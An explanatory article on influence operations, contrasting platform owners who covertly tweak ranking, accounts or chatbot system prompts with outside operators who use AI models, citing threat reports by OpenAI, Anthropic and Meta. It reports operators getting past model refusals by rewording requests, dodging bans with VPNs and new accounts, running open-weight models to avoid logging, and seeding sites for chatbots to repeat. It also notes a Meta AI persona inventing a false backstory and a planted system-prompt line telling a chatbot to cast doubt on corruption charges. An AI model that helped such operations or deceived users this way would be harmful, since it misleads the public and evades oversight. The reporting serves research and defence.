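# Influence operations run by platform owners

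## What counts as an influence operation when the platform's owner runs it?

An influence operation is an organised effort to change what a public believes or does while hiding who is behind it or how it works. Research mostly concerns outside operators, such as governments, marketing firms or campaigners, who have only the access of a user, an advertiser or a paying customer and therefore rely on fake accounts. A platform's owner can pursue the same end by changing the platform's ranking, accounts, data or AI assistant. The owner here is whoever can order those changes, whether a proprietor, an executive, a parent company or a state that directs them.

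The Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain gave an early illustration in *Facebook Could Decide an Election Without Anyone Ever Finding Out* (The New Republic, 2014). He began with an experiment from 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, when Facebook let political scientists put a graphic in the feeds of tens of millions of users. The graphic had a link to find a polling place, an "I voted" button, and photos of up to six friends who had already pressed it. Other users got a plain reminder or none. The researchers then matched users' names against voting records. People who saw their friends' faces were 0.39 percent more likely to vote than people who got no reminder, and the researchers estimated that the experiment produced 340,000 extra votes in total, 60,000 of them directly.

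Zittrain then imagined that Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Facebook, favours a candidate and sends the reminder to vote only to users whose "likes" mark them as probable supporters. This would involve no false statements or fake accounts, and the users left out would not know that a reminder had been sent. A few hundred votes can decide an election, as in 2000, when George W. Bush won Florida, and so the presidency, by 537. Zittrain calls the practice digital gerrymandering, after the drawing of electoral districts to suit a party. Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, told an Indian television network in 2014 that "Facebook would never try to control elections," according to Nextgov's *How Facebook Could Tilt the 2016 Election* (2016).

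### Feeds, APIs and system prompts

The scenario depends on how a feed works. A feed is a selection of posts from a user's friends and followed accounts, often mixed with posts from strangers. When the user opens the app, software called a ranking system (or recommender system) gathers a pool of candidate posts and predicts how likely the user is to like, reply to or keep watching each one. It multiplies each prediction by a weight the company has chosen, adds up the results for each post, and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top.

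Suppose a platform ranks posts by their predicted likes and replies, counting a like as 1 and a reply as 10. A post with a 10 percent chance of a like and a 2 percent chance of a reply scores 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. It ranks above a post with a 20 percent chance of a like and a 0.5 percent chance of a reply, which scores 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25. If the company then multiplies the scores of certain accounts by 1.5, and the second post comes from one of them, its score rises to 0.375 and it moves above the first post. A rule that raises scores this way is a boost, and one that lowers them is a demotion. Companies use both for ordinary reasons, such as pushing down spam.

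Users see only the final order of a feed or a page of search results, not what they would have seen if the platform had not changed the order. Feeds and search results, Zittrain wrote, "have no baseline." He contrasted this with Google's protest in January 2012, when it blacked out the logo on its home page to oppose an anti-piracy bill. Anyone could see that Google was campaigning.

Two more terms matter because platforms now come with AI models. An API (application programming interface) lets outside software send requests to a company's systems. A firm that wants a thousand fake product reviews can have its own program request them through an AI company's API. The AI company can log every request against the firm's account, so an outside operator who works this way leaves a record that another company holds. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company gives its chatbot ahead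 of the user's message, such as to keep answers short or to avoid medical advice. Users do not normally see it, and adding one sentence to it can change the answers that everybody gets.

### Definitions from the platform's side

Scholars have no agreed definition of an influence operation, and *Influence Operations in Social Networks* (2025) reports little consensus even on how to describe one. In practice, the field has borrowed Facebook's term. Goldstein (2024) notes in *Old Meets New in Online Influence* that much of the field uses "influence operations" to mean what Meta, Facebook's parent company, calls "coordinated inauthentic behaviour".

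Facebook's first definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour was loose enough to cover a platform's owner. Nathaniel Gleicher, the company's head of cybersecurity policy, described groups of pages or people who work together "to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing" (quoted in EU DisinfoLab, 2021). An owner and a few engineers who secretly tilt a feed fit that description well, but they do not fit later versions. Gleicher (2019), in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, wrote that Facebook acts on behaviour regardless of who the actors are or what they say, but the behaviours he listed included evading "our enforcement efforts". Meta's current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, requires the deception to come from a network of inauthentic accounts, pages or groups under common control, with the aim of "deceiving Meta or our community" or escaping enforcement.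 It defines the coordinated form as the sophisticated kind, in which "false identities are central to the operation".

An owner who edits the ranking system needs no false identity, has no enforcement to escape and can hardly deceive itself. Meta has also removed the two older phrases in its policy that came closest to describing a secret boost to content. One banned using inauthentic accounts to mislead users about how popular content was, and the other was a condition that operators "primarily seek to manipulate public debate".

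DISARM, an open catalogue that the EU's diplomatic service uses to code disinformation cases, takes the same standpoint. Its current version sorts operators' conduct into 16 tactics and 391 techniques and separately lists 140 countermeasures, according to Debunk.org's *Disinformation Analysis and Risk Management (DISARM)*. One technique, "Manipulate Platform Algorithm", is described in the DISARM Foundation's *Technique T0121* as an operation that studies a platform's algorithm and then behaves so as to gain exposure from it, for instance by using bots to make a post look popular. The recorded example is from Kenya in 2021, where people earned roughly $10 to $15 for joining three campaigns a day, tweeting chosen hashtags until they reached Twitter's trending list.

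So the algorithm's owner is the injured party and also the defender. DISARM Foundation's *Counter C00107*, which covers content moderation, lists the platform's administrator as the actor. The catalogue can treat even an owner's ranking decision as background to someone else's operation. DISARM Foundation's *DISARM Techniques* includes paid accounts among an operator's assets because X (formerly Twitter) gave priority to posts from paying accounts as of September 2024. The manipulator in that entry is the customer who buys the account.

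Before the 2016 US presidential election, platforms generally had no clear policy against influence operations and no team in charge of stopping them, according to *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting* (François and douek, 2021). Then it emerged that the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm, had used Facebook, Twitter, Google and other services to influence American voters. In April 2017 three members of Facebook's security team published a white paper that extended the team's work from hacking, malware and spam to attempts to manipulate civic discourse. The job therefore fell to people who specialized in keeping intruders out. Facebook first used the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" in July 2018, when it removed more of the Agency's accounts.

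DISARM has similar origins. According to the DISARM Foundation's *A brief history of DISARM*, it began with a workshop on hybrid warfare in the summer of 2018. Its makers built the first version in 2019 to match ATT&CK, a catalogue of the methods hackers use against computer systems. In that setting, the system's owner is assumed to be the victim.

Researchers still picture the operator as an outsider. *Gaming Consensus* (2026), a study of crowdsourced fact-checking, assumes an adversary who controls a number of accounts and can see only public information. The adversary has these accounts rate old notes so that they appear to hold differing views, then has them all endorse one target note, which the system counts as agreement across a divide. The platform's owner could publish the same note by lowering a threshold, but the threat model doesn't cover this. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025)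 defines algorithmic manipulation as "the intentional exploitation of platform algorithms and systems" to amplify or suppress narratives. This could cover an owner, but the paper's example is of outsiders gaming Twitter's trending list during the 2019 Istanbul elections. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) observes that the standard models mainly describe what operators do. One of these models starts with acquiring assets, which an owner already has.

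The companies did not necessarily plan to exempt owners. A company criticized for letting Russian trolls in had good reason to write rules about trolls. But the companies also decide which campaigns to look for and which to announce, as François and douek stress, and they hold the internal data behind the field's strongest attributions, as Goldstein points out. A public record compiled this way was unlikely to include a case against a platform.

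### Four tests

A definition that covers platform owners has to start from the change to the system, because there may be no suspicious accounts to examine. Four tests are enough to sort most cases: authority, disclosure, direction and departure.

Authority is the question of whether someone with the power to direct the platform decided on the change, or whether it came from an accident or an employee acting without permission. DISARM cannot be used to determine this, because its codes describe behaviour and the actor has to be identified by other methods. An owner who discovers an accidental tilt and chooses to keep it has also made a decision.

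Disclosure concerns whether an ordinary user could have learned of the change. A policy that reserves the right to arrange feeds and search results however the company likes should not count as disclosure, because it doesn't tell users about any particular change. Zittrain noted that companies already publish such policies, and that a company could therefore argue that an effort to sway turnout needs no special notice.

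Direction means that the change favours a particular view, person or interest. It is central to Zittrain's definition of digital gerrymandering, quoted in Paste's *Digital Gerrymandering and the Dangerous Influence of the Internet on Politics*, in which the intermediary selects information "to meet its agenda rather than to serve its users". Almost any change to a ranking system helps somebody, so a lopsided result is not enough on its own, and what matters most is whether that result was the purpose of the change.

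Departure is a mismatch between what the system does and what users have been told about it, whereas non-disclosure means users were not told. Zittrain noted that none of these companies actually promises neutral algorithms, so on that basis the owner in the voting scenario breaks no promise. But Sandberg said publicly that the company would never try to control elections. That told users something about the system, and a selective voting reminder would make it false.

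The authority and direction tests together establish owner steering, which is a deliberate change by the owner that serves the owner's ends. The disclosure and departure tests show whether the owner hid it. Owner steering becomes an influence operation when it is hidden and aims to affect what the public believes or does. The tests give the following results for five invented cases.

| Case | Did the owner order it? | Disclosed? | Favours a view or interest? | Departs from what users heard? | Influence operation? |
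|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug | No | No | Yes, by accident | Yes | No |
| Engagement-driven skew | The goal, not the skew | The goal, not the skew | Yes, as a side effect | No | Disputed |
| Open editorial policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Unauthorised employee's edit | No, by the company's account | No | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Covert boost | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a fault in a network's language-detection software halves the ranking scores of posts in a minority language for nine days before a regional vote. Most speakers of that language back the same party, which may lose seats as a result. The network's help pages say that language has no effect on ranking. There is no influence operation as long as nobody in charge knows about the fault, because nobody chose the result. But if a vice-president reads the error report on the third day, likes the effect and tells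 the engineers to wait until after polling day to fix it, the same code becomes a covert demotion.

A network that trains its ranking system to predict replies, and says so, is harder to classify. Angry posts draw more replies, and one party's politicians write angrier posts, so their posts reach a third more people than their rivals' do. In the company's defence, its goal is commercial and publicly stated, and any party could have gained from it. Zittrain would allow feeds to differ along political lines so long as the algorithm is designed to give users what they want. Critics can answer that a reply doesn't prove that anyone wanted the post, that replies bring in advertising revenue, and that a company that has measured the skew and left it in place has accepted it. Knowing about the skew makes the company answerable for it, but an influence operation needs an aim, so this case counts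 as one only if the company keeps the skew because of who benefits.

A network that announces it will rank posts in favour of nuclear power above posts against it, and puts a notice at the top of every feed, is steering its users with their knowledge. That is no more an influence operation than Google's blacked-out logo was, whatever limits the law may set on an owner's editorial freedom. If the notice were in the fortieth paragraph of the terms of service instead, the ranking would be closer to an influence operation, because fewer users would know about it. The legal scholar evelyn douek has called coordination and authenticity "matters of degree", in a passage that appears in the Berkman Klein Center's *What Does “Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior” Actually Mean?* (2020), and the same is true of disclosure.

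In the fourth case, an engineer at a chatbot company adds a line to the system prompt at three in the morning, telling the chatbot to cast doubt on corruption charges against a minister whenever a user asks about them. The company finds the line two days later and calls it unauthorised. The edit is clearly covert and political. It is debatable whether one person adding one line counts as an organised effort. It is also unclear whose effort it was, because the company itself called the edit unauthorised, and an owner who had ordered it would have good reason to say the same. The company could support its account by publishing the line, its date and the record of who approved what, rather than quietly deleting it.

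A covert boost is easier to classify. A platform's owner might tell three engineers to multiply by 1.5 the ranking scores of politicians who oppose a new tax on the company, while the help page still tells users that the order of their feed depends on what they interact with. Meta's policy on inauthentic behaviour would not cover this, because every account is genuine and every post is somebody's real opinion, but it is still an influence operation. The clause that lets the company rank posts as it sees fit may help it in a contract dispute, but the help page still gives users a false account of why they see those politicians so often.

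## How do outside operators use AI models, and where are they stopped?

An outside operator who wanted to boost those same politicians in people's feeds could not change the multiplier, and would have to write posts, set up accounts to publish them and hope that the platform's ranking system promoted them. AI models now help with most of these steps, and each step runs through a service that someone else owns.

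Most of what the public knows about how outside operators use AI models comes from threat reports, in which companies describe misuse they have found and stopped. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google and Meta all publish them. Meta says it has taken down more than 200 networks since 2017, though the total includes spying and organised harassment as well as influence operations. AI takes up a growing part of Meta's work. Its *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) includes a case of domestic activity in Pakistan that made wide use of AI, and its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) has a section on AI-enabled operations.

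OpenAI and Anthropic use the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution, a US research organisation, to grade how far the operations they find have spread. The scale doesn't measure whether an operation changed anyone's mind. It runs from One, for activity confined to a single community on a single platform, to Six. An operation reaches Four when mainstream media carry its material.

| Stage | Who can see it | Who can cut it off |
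|---|---|---|
| Access to a model | The model's provider | The provider, by banning the account |
| Writing and translation | The provider, unless the model runs on the operator's own computers | The provider, by refusing or banning |
| Accounts and websites | The platform, the hosting company, the payment firm | The same companies |
| Posting | The platform, and anyone who reads the posts | The platform |
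| Reach | The platform in full, researchers in part | The platform, and editors who are offered a story |

### Access, writing and accounts

OpenAI does not allow access from Russia or China, and Anthropic blocks Iran, but operators in all three countries get through with VPNs, which hide where a connection comes from. Operators often give themselves away in what they tell the model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that three groups of Iranian propagandists signed up with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, then repeatedly told Claude their locations, institutions and jobs. Bans have limited effect because operators can open new accounts. One man's operation in Bangladesh, which invented news in favour of the ousted Awami League party, went through 29 Claude accounts.

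A social media company usually notices an operation once its posts are circulating. The AI model's provider may notice it earlier, while the operators are still planning and drafting, but can no longer see it once the material is posted.

Anthropic attributed one of the largest operations it found to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. LKM used Claude to write articles for about 70 fake local news sites and to rewrite real journalists' stories with a political slant, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for two audiences. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. A matching set of X accounts shared the links, supported by more than 250 fake commenters. Hardly any real people responded, and Anthropic rated the operation Category Two. The sites' coordination was visible on 11 September 2025, when they published almost identical articles about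 the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another.

A model can also refuse a request. Claude refused to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants for a Russian operator who wanted the security forces to act against them, so the operator used anonymous sources instead. The same operator used Claude for a lot of office work, including employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and a scoring system for deciding which staff to fire. Claude also refused several requests from a technology company in Istanbul that was building an election-manipulation platform for Malaysia, but the company kept asking in milder words. Anthropic stopped both by removing their accounts.

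Anthropic removed the Istanbul company's access to Claude, but only X could remove the company's roughly 1,000 fake X accounts. The company had used Claude to build control panels for these accounts, where a user could set how many artificial views each target should receive. One request was for a million views for the Malaysian prime minister. The panels recorded large totals, but Anthropic cannot check them because the company's own software produced them. Anthropic rated this operation Category Two as well.

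Other companies hold other evidence about these operations. LKM's sites all ran on one shared hosting set-up, which tied them to a single operator, and Anthropic published the identifier so that others could act on it. When US prosecutors charged the Internet Research Agency in 2018, they thanked PayPal, Facebook and Twitter for cooperating, according to François and douek. Facebook shows any user where a page's managers are, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes supposedly Argentine news pages whose managers were in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan.

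Nobody sees the whole operation, so many investigations start with a tip. A tip from Meta led OpenAI to a Russian account used to write articles for African news sites. Meta's *Q1 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) describes a network that Meta removed before it had built an audience, after a tip from Google's threat analysts. Anthropic learned of the Russian operator in the Central African Republic from All Eyes on Wagner, a group of outside investigators that tracks Russian mercenaries.

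### Reaching an audience

In May 2024 Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said in a story carried by Michigan Public (2024) that AI helps operators with volume and translation but does not solve their main problem, which is getting the material in front of people credibly. OpenAI later found a case close to a controlled test. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian network with a large Telegram following, generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and investigators found six of them on six different X accounts. One tweet got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views on an account with 827 followers. Because the same model wrote all of the tweets at the same time, the difference almost certainly came from the accounts.

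An operator without a following can try to reach someone else's audience. The Russian operator in the Central African Republic had a local FM station that broadcast the scripts every day, which earned a Category Four rating. Two operations described in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) used journalists and editors instead.

OpenAI called the Russian operation Dark Clark, after Mia Clark, an AI-generated persona who supposedly ran a Latin American think tank. Its local employees apparently did not know that they worked for Russians. The operation aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, and the operators used ChatGPT mostly to write progress reports for their superiors. In one report, they described posing as an education authority in Peru and persuading schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader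 whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish news site picked it up, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban for Bandera's admirers, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). OpenAI rated Dark Clark a 5, but also found that the operators had taken credit for events they had not caused, so their progress reports are poor evidence of success unless somebody checks them.

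The Iranian operation, Bogus Bylines, invented at least seven journalists and used ChatGPT to pitch and polish their articles, mostly on the war between the United States and Iran. About a dozen small and medium-sized outlets ran almost 100 of them. The articles often drew few comments or reactions, Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, and the operation was rated 4. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled to write English that such outlets would accept. This suggests that AI can also help with distribution when an editor who judges the prose decides what runs. But the writing only got the articles into print, and no ranking system then carried them to a mass audience.

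Operators who hide carefully also tend to limit their own reach. Goldstein cites a network in India that showed its posts only to accounts it had befriended, which made the posts harder for Meta to find and harder for anyone else to read.

### Open-weight models

A provider can only see requests that reach its own computers. The developers of open-weight models publish the trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it privately. When they do, no company logs the requests, refuses them or bans the user.

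According to OpenAI's February 2026 report, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked in mid-October 2025 for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without its help. Other reports the user brought to ChatGPT described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen running on the operators' own machines.

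The campaign still had to post on platforms, which removed almost 200 of its accounts in the first few days, by the user's own count. OpenAI's investigators found YouTube videos with no more than four views each and posts on X that typically drew no response, though they probably did not find everything. An operator who uses an open-weight model can't be cut off by an AI provider, but platforms can still remove the operator's accounts.

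The use of local models also distorts the public record. OpenAI learned of this campaign only because someone used ChatGPT for its paperwork. An operator who used only local models would not appear in any AI provider's report, and only a platform or an outside researcher could find the operation, from its accounts and posts.

### AI swarms and pages written for chatbots

In 2026, researchers warned in the journal *Science* about what they called AI swarms. These would be large numbers of AI-run personas that keep a memory and a steady identity, pursue a common goal and adjust to how people respond, with little human direction. Older networks of automated accounts tend to repeat themselves, but the personas in a swarm could each write differently and join real conversations, so readers might mistake their posts for independent agreement.

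The closest published case is an operation that Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition movement in exile. Its staff shared an AI agent, a model that carries out a series of tasks by itself. The agent's stored files held approved sources and standing instructions, so it could keep producing material without a person directing each session. The operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate him, and hold live political conversations with his contacts, who were unaware of the imitation as far as Anthropic can tell. People still managed the work closely. A committee approved content, and at least four of those involved worked for the movement's official media. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two.

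Matching posts exposed LKM, but a real swarm's posts would not match. A swarm would still need accounts, internet connections and somewhere to run the model. A platform can look for accounts that appear together or act in coordination even when their words differ. Outside researchers work mainly from public posts, so they would have much less evidence.

Operators may also be able to use chatbots to reach people who never visit their sites. Many chatbots search the web to answer questions, and developers train models on web text, so an operator can fill sites with articles on a subject that few others cover and hope that chatbots will repeat them as fact. Researchers suspect that Russian-aligned networks are doing this with sites that republish propaganda in many languages and attract few visitors, but they disagree about how often chatbots use the material. LKM designed its articles to help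 its sites rank higher in search engines, which could also make chatbots more likely to use them, though Anthropic does not report that LKM intended this.

The Breakout Scale would not capture this kind of success, because a site with no visitors looks like a failure. The company that runs the chatbot is best placed to notice it, since it can see which pages an answer drew on. It can also exclude those pages.

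### Who writes the record

Outsiders have confirmed parts of these cases. NBC News counted at least 21 articles by four of the invented Iranian journalists in one outlet, the Middle East Monitor, which has since removed the author pages. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how ChatGPT users in Russia promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-styled expert community. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that some of the researchers the institute listed called the affiliation false.

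Readers otherwise depend on the companies for information. Goldstein points out that the law does not usually require platforms to remove political influence operations, and outside researchers rarely learn how a company found a network. Meta used to share data on networks with research groups such as Graphika before taking them down, but it seems to do so less often now. According to Meta's own list, it reported every quarter until early 2025 and now reports twice a year.

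A company's interests can affect which operations it reports. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write posts for X. One blamed data centres for rising electricity bills in the United States. The other criticised US tariffs and was linked to accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had leaked. Most of the posts drew little or no engagement, and OpenAI rated the activity Category One. The evidence may be sound, but OpenAI gave a whole report to operations that had reached almost nobody and that targeted its own industry and, in one case, OpenAI itself.

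All these investigations begin with a suspicious user, customer or network, and the threat reports do not cover changes the companies make to their own ranking systems, models or system prompts.

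## What can an owner do that an outside operator cannot?

A platform's owner arranges the feed, decides who may have an account, holds the records of what users do, and controls the parts of the app where nobody else can post. An outside operator has to compete for places in the feed.

### Ranking

A ranking system's weighted sum of predicted reactions can be written as a formula. X (2026) has published the sum for its own feed, and a boost or demotion multiplies it:

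score = (w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + … + wₙ × pₙ) × m

Each p is the predicted probability of one reaction, each w is its weight, and m is the boost or demotion. X's system predicts about sixty reactions, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of code that X released in August 2026. The weights include 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for reporting the post. The weight for a report is so large because the predicted probability of a report is, on average, less than a thousandth of that of a like, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026), a Russian article on the same code.

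Suppose a city is about to vote on a new airport. A user follows the authors of three invented posts, so m is 1 for each of them, and the system predicts these reactions:

| Post | Like | Reply | Copied link | Report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's wedding photo | 24% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0.270 |
| An argument against the airport | 10% | 4% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.247 |
| An argument for the airport | 12% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.005% | 0.188 |

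The photo's score is 0.5 × 0.24 + 5 × 0.03 = 0.27. An owner who wants the airport can set m to 1.5 for posts that support it. The argument for the airport then scores 0.282 and moves from last place to first. If the owner instead sets m to 0.75 for posts that oppose the airport, the argument against it scores 0.185 and drops to last.

The owner can get a similar result without any rule about airports. If a reply counts for 1 instead of 5, the photo scores 0.150, the argument for the airport 0.108 and the argument against it 0.087. This works because, in the example, opponents of the airport start arguments while supporters share links, and the owner has the data to see this. The company could announce the change as a way to reduce quarrelling, and the change might well have that effect.

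Companies routinely make changes of this kind. In July 2026 Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced "a small tweak" that would show people more posts from their mutuals, the accounts that they follow and that follow them back. *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Bier said the reply section had come to feel like a battleground among strangers. The tweak raises the weight of a reply from 5 to 20 when the post is an original one from a mutual. It has no obvious political direction, and X told its users about it, but it shows how much a company can alter by changing a single number.

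The order of posts in a feed matters because people stop reading before the end. Instagram reported that its users saw only 30 percent of the posts in their feeds in 2016, according to *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. But raising a post's ranking score by half does not raise its views by half. In 2023, Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four. Narayanan writes in the institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* that the gain in reach could have been less than twofold or more than fourfold, and that only the company could find out, by testing it.

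The effects of demotion can be just as hard to predict. Narayanan simulated a post that spreads as users reshare it. When he cut each user's chance of seeing the post by 10 percent, it reached almost as many people as before. When he cut the chance by 20 percent, its reach fell tenfold. A post keeps spreading only while each reader brings in, on average, at least one more reader, so a small cut near that threshold can stop it. The figures depend on the simulated network, but the threshold is a general feature of things that spread from person to person.

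A user whose post is demoted may not suspect it, because followers can still find the post in their feeds and reach varies widely anyway. On TikTok, an account's most viewed video gets on average 64 times as many views as its median video.

Outside operators can try to push a rival's post down by reporting it in large numbers. According to Antipov, X's ranking system counts a report only if the post reached that user through the home feed, so reports from people who followed a link from a chat group should have little effect on its ranking. JOPR adds that mass reports might still influence X's moderation systems, which work separately from the ranking score.

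### Accounts

An owner also decides how trustworthy an account looks. X sells the blue checkmark that it once gave to accounts whose identity it had confirmed. PPC Land's *European Commission fines X €120 million for transparency violations* quotes the Commission's finding that anyone can now pay for "verified" status "without the company meaningfully verifying who is behind the account". An outside operator can buy the badge, but only the owner can change what it means, or grant and withdraw it for its own reasons.

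Follow suggestions have longer-lasting effects. X places a panel of suggested accounts at the sixth position in the feed. If the user follows one of them, X stops applying to its original posts the factor of 0.75 that it applies to posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. X also drops 26 of the checks that can hide the account's posts from the user. An owner who chose the names on the panel could therefore improve an account's standing with millions of people, who would remember choosing to follow it.

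The owner can exempt favoured accounts from the rules, for example by having the spam filter skip a list of accounts. From outside, an exemption looks much like slow moderation. The owner can also limit the reach of accounts they dislike. X's system, for instance, has labels that leave a post visible to the author's followers but keep it out of recommendations to strangers. One label, reserved for emergencies, puts a post behind a warning and removes it from home feeds. A platform needs something like this for events such as a live-streamed shooting, but the owner decides what counts as an emergency.

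Suspension is more drastic than labeling and easier to notice, since the suspended user knows at once. Labels used to be much harder to discover. X has begun to let some users download a summary of the labels on their accounts and posts, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

An owner can create accounts as well. Around the start of 2025, users came across Instagram and Facebook profiles that Meta had made and ran with AI. One, called Liv, had a bio that began "Proud Black queer momma of 2". Another, Grandpa Brian, was presented as a retired entrepreneur born in Harlem in 1938. *Meta scrambles to delete its own AI accounts after backlash intensifies* (Morrow, 2025) reported that Liv's profile carried the label "AI managed by Meta" and that its pictures had a small watermark. But when Morrow questioned the Brian chatbot, it produced a false story that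 its makers had interviewed 100 retirees through a nonexistent charity. Users also found that they could not block the accounts. Meta called this a bug and deleted the profiles.

Meta's AI profiles were labeled to show users who ran them, and there is no sign of a political aim, so they were not an influence operation. Meta's ownership also did not win them an audience. 404 Media's *Meta's AI Profiles Are Indistinguishable From Terrible Spam That Took Over Facebook* calls them a "colossal failure" and notes that many were already dead when the outcry began. An owner who dropped the label and boosted such accounts could probably win them a larger audience, and the company's own investigators would have little reason to look for them.

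Meta also writes the rules for everybody else's AI accounts. *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real* (Clarke, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Instagram began to limit recommendations for AI-generated influencers that do not disclose what they are. *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Dupré, 2026) reports that in December Meta said it would limit the reach of any realistic AI-generated content without a label and stop recommending repeat offenders to new people. These rules hinder outside operators, but if Meta ran unlabelled accounts itself, it would decide whether to apply the rules to them.

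### Data and experiments

Platforms record what each user watches, skips and shares. Narayanan estimates that a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of more than half a million videos, if the average video lasts 20 seconds and the person skips half of them. Recommendation software can infer a user's age, gender and race from such records, even if no engineer designed it to. Political views are probably no harder to infer for people who watch political videos.

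The platform's predictions are poor for any one person and post. Users engage with fewer than 1 percent of recommended posts on most platforms, and with a little over 5 percent on TikTok. But the predictions are accurate in aggregate, which is enough for an owner to find the groups most likely to be undecided about an airport. An outside operator has to guess from public posts or buy advertising aimed at broad categories of user.

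Owners can also run randomised tests, as Facebook did with its voting reminder in 2010. The company randomly assigns users to groups, shows each group something different, and compares what they do next. Any difference too large to be explained by chance comes from what the company showed them. X's code has a permanent mechanism for such tests. It sorts every pairing of a post and a viewer into one of 100 fixed buckets, so that the company can withhold the post in a chosen percentage of pairings and measure the effect. That percentage is zero in the released version.

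The owner of a platform with 100 million daily users could test two versions of a feed on just 1 percent of them. With 500,000 people in each group, the test could detect a difference of about 0.3 percentage points in the share who do something that half would do anyway. An outside operator can post two slogans and count the likes, but the ranking system shows each to a different audience, so the comparison can be badly misleading, as the Rybar tweets showed. Advertisers can run randomised tests of their own ads, but they pay for the views, and the platform keeps a record of the test.

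### Home pages and notifications

An owner can put a message at the top of a platform's home page or send an alert to every phone that has the app, which no user can do. X's code puts the company's own prompts at the top of the feed and surveys in twelfth place, and neither needs a high ranking score to appear there. An outside operator can usually send a notification to a stranger's phone only by mentioning or messaging that person, who can mute the account.

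A message sent to every user, like Google's blacked-out logo, is easy to notice. An owner who wants secrecy could send it to only some users, as in Zittrain's voting scenario, or influence users through the choice of ordinary messages. For example, the owner of an app that sends one news alert a day could pick stories that embarrass a particular minister. Every alert would be true, and a user would have to keep a list for weeks to notice the pattern.

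### How much reach an owner can add

Suppose that 100 million people use a platform every day and each sees 100 posts, which makes 10 billion views. If the owner raises one viewpoint's share of those views from 4 percent to 4.5 percent, that viewpoint gains 50 million views a day, or one extra post every two days for the average user. An outside operator with 1,000 accounts, each posting 10 times a day and getting 200 views per post, would gain 2 million views a day. The operator would need 25,000 such accounts to match the owner.

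The result depends on the assumptions. Swipe Insight's *X Releases Core Algorithm Code* (2026), a brief news digest, reports that the average X user sees only 20 to 30 posts a day. At 25 posts, the owner's gain shrinks to 12.5 million views, about six times the operator's. The assumed 200 views per post may be too high for the operator, since the YouTube videos that OpenAI traced to the campaign against Sanae Takaichi got four views at most. But an operator who controls one popular account could get more views than the whole network of 1,000 accounts by posting 14 times a day with 150,000 views per post.

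The owner could also aim the 50 million views at 5 million users whose records suggest they are undecided. Each would then see ten extra posts a day, which would have more effect per person and be easier to notice.

The extra views cost the owner very little. Chatain (2022) explains in *The business model of content-sharing platforms and the supply of content moderation* that platforms have high fixed costs but spend almost nothing to serve one more user. A boosted post takes the place of another in the same feed, so the owner loses only what the displaced post would have earned by keeping the user interested.

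| | Outside operator | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Access | That of a user, advertiser or API customer | Ranking, accounts, internal data, home page and notifications |
| Cost per extra view | Staff, accounts and content, or advertising fees | Close to zero |
| Reach | Whatever the ranking system allows, often very little | Potentially every user |
| Targeting | Public groups and hashtags, advertising categories | Individual users, by their past behaviour |
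| Feedback | Public counts of views and likes, advertising reports | Randomised tests and full internal records |
| Deniability | Weak once somebody links the accounts | Strong, because the change can pass for a product decision |
| What stops them | Platforms and AI providers that remove accounts | Staff, users, advertisers, regulators |
| Risk if exposed | Loss of accounts, occasionally criminal charges | Fines, lost custom, damage to reputation |

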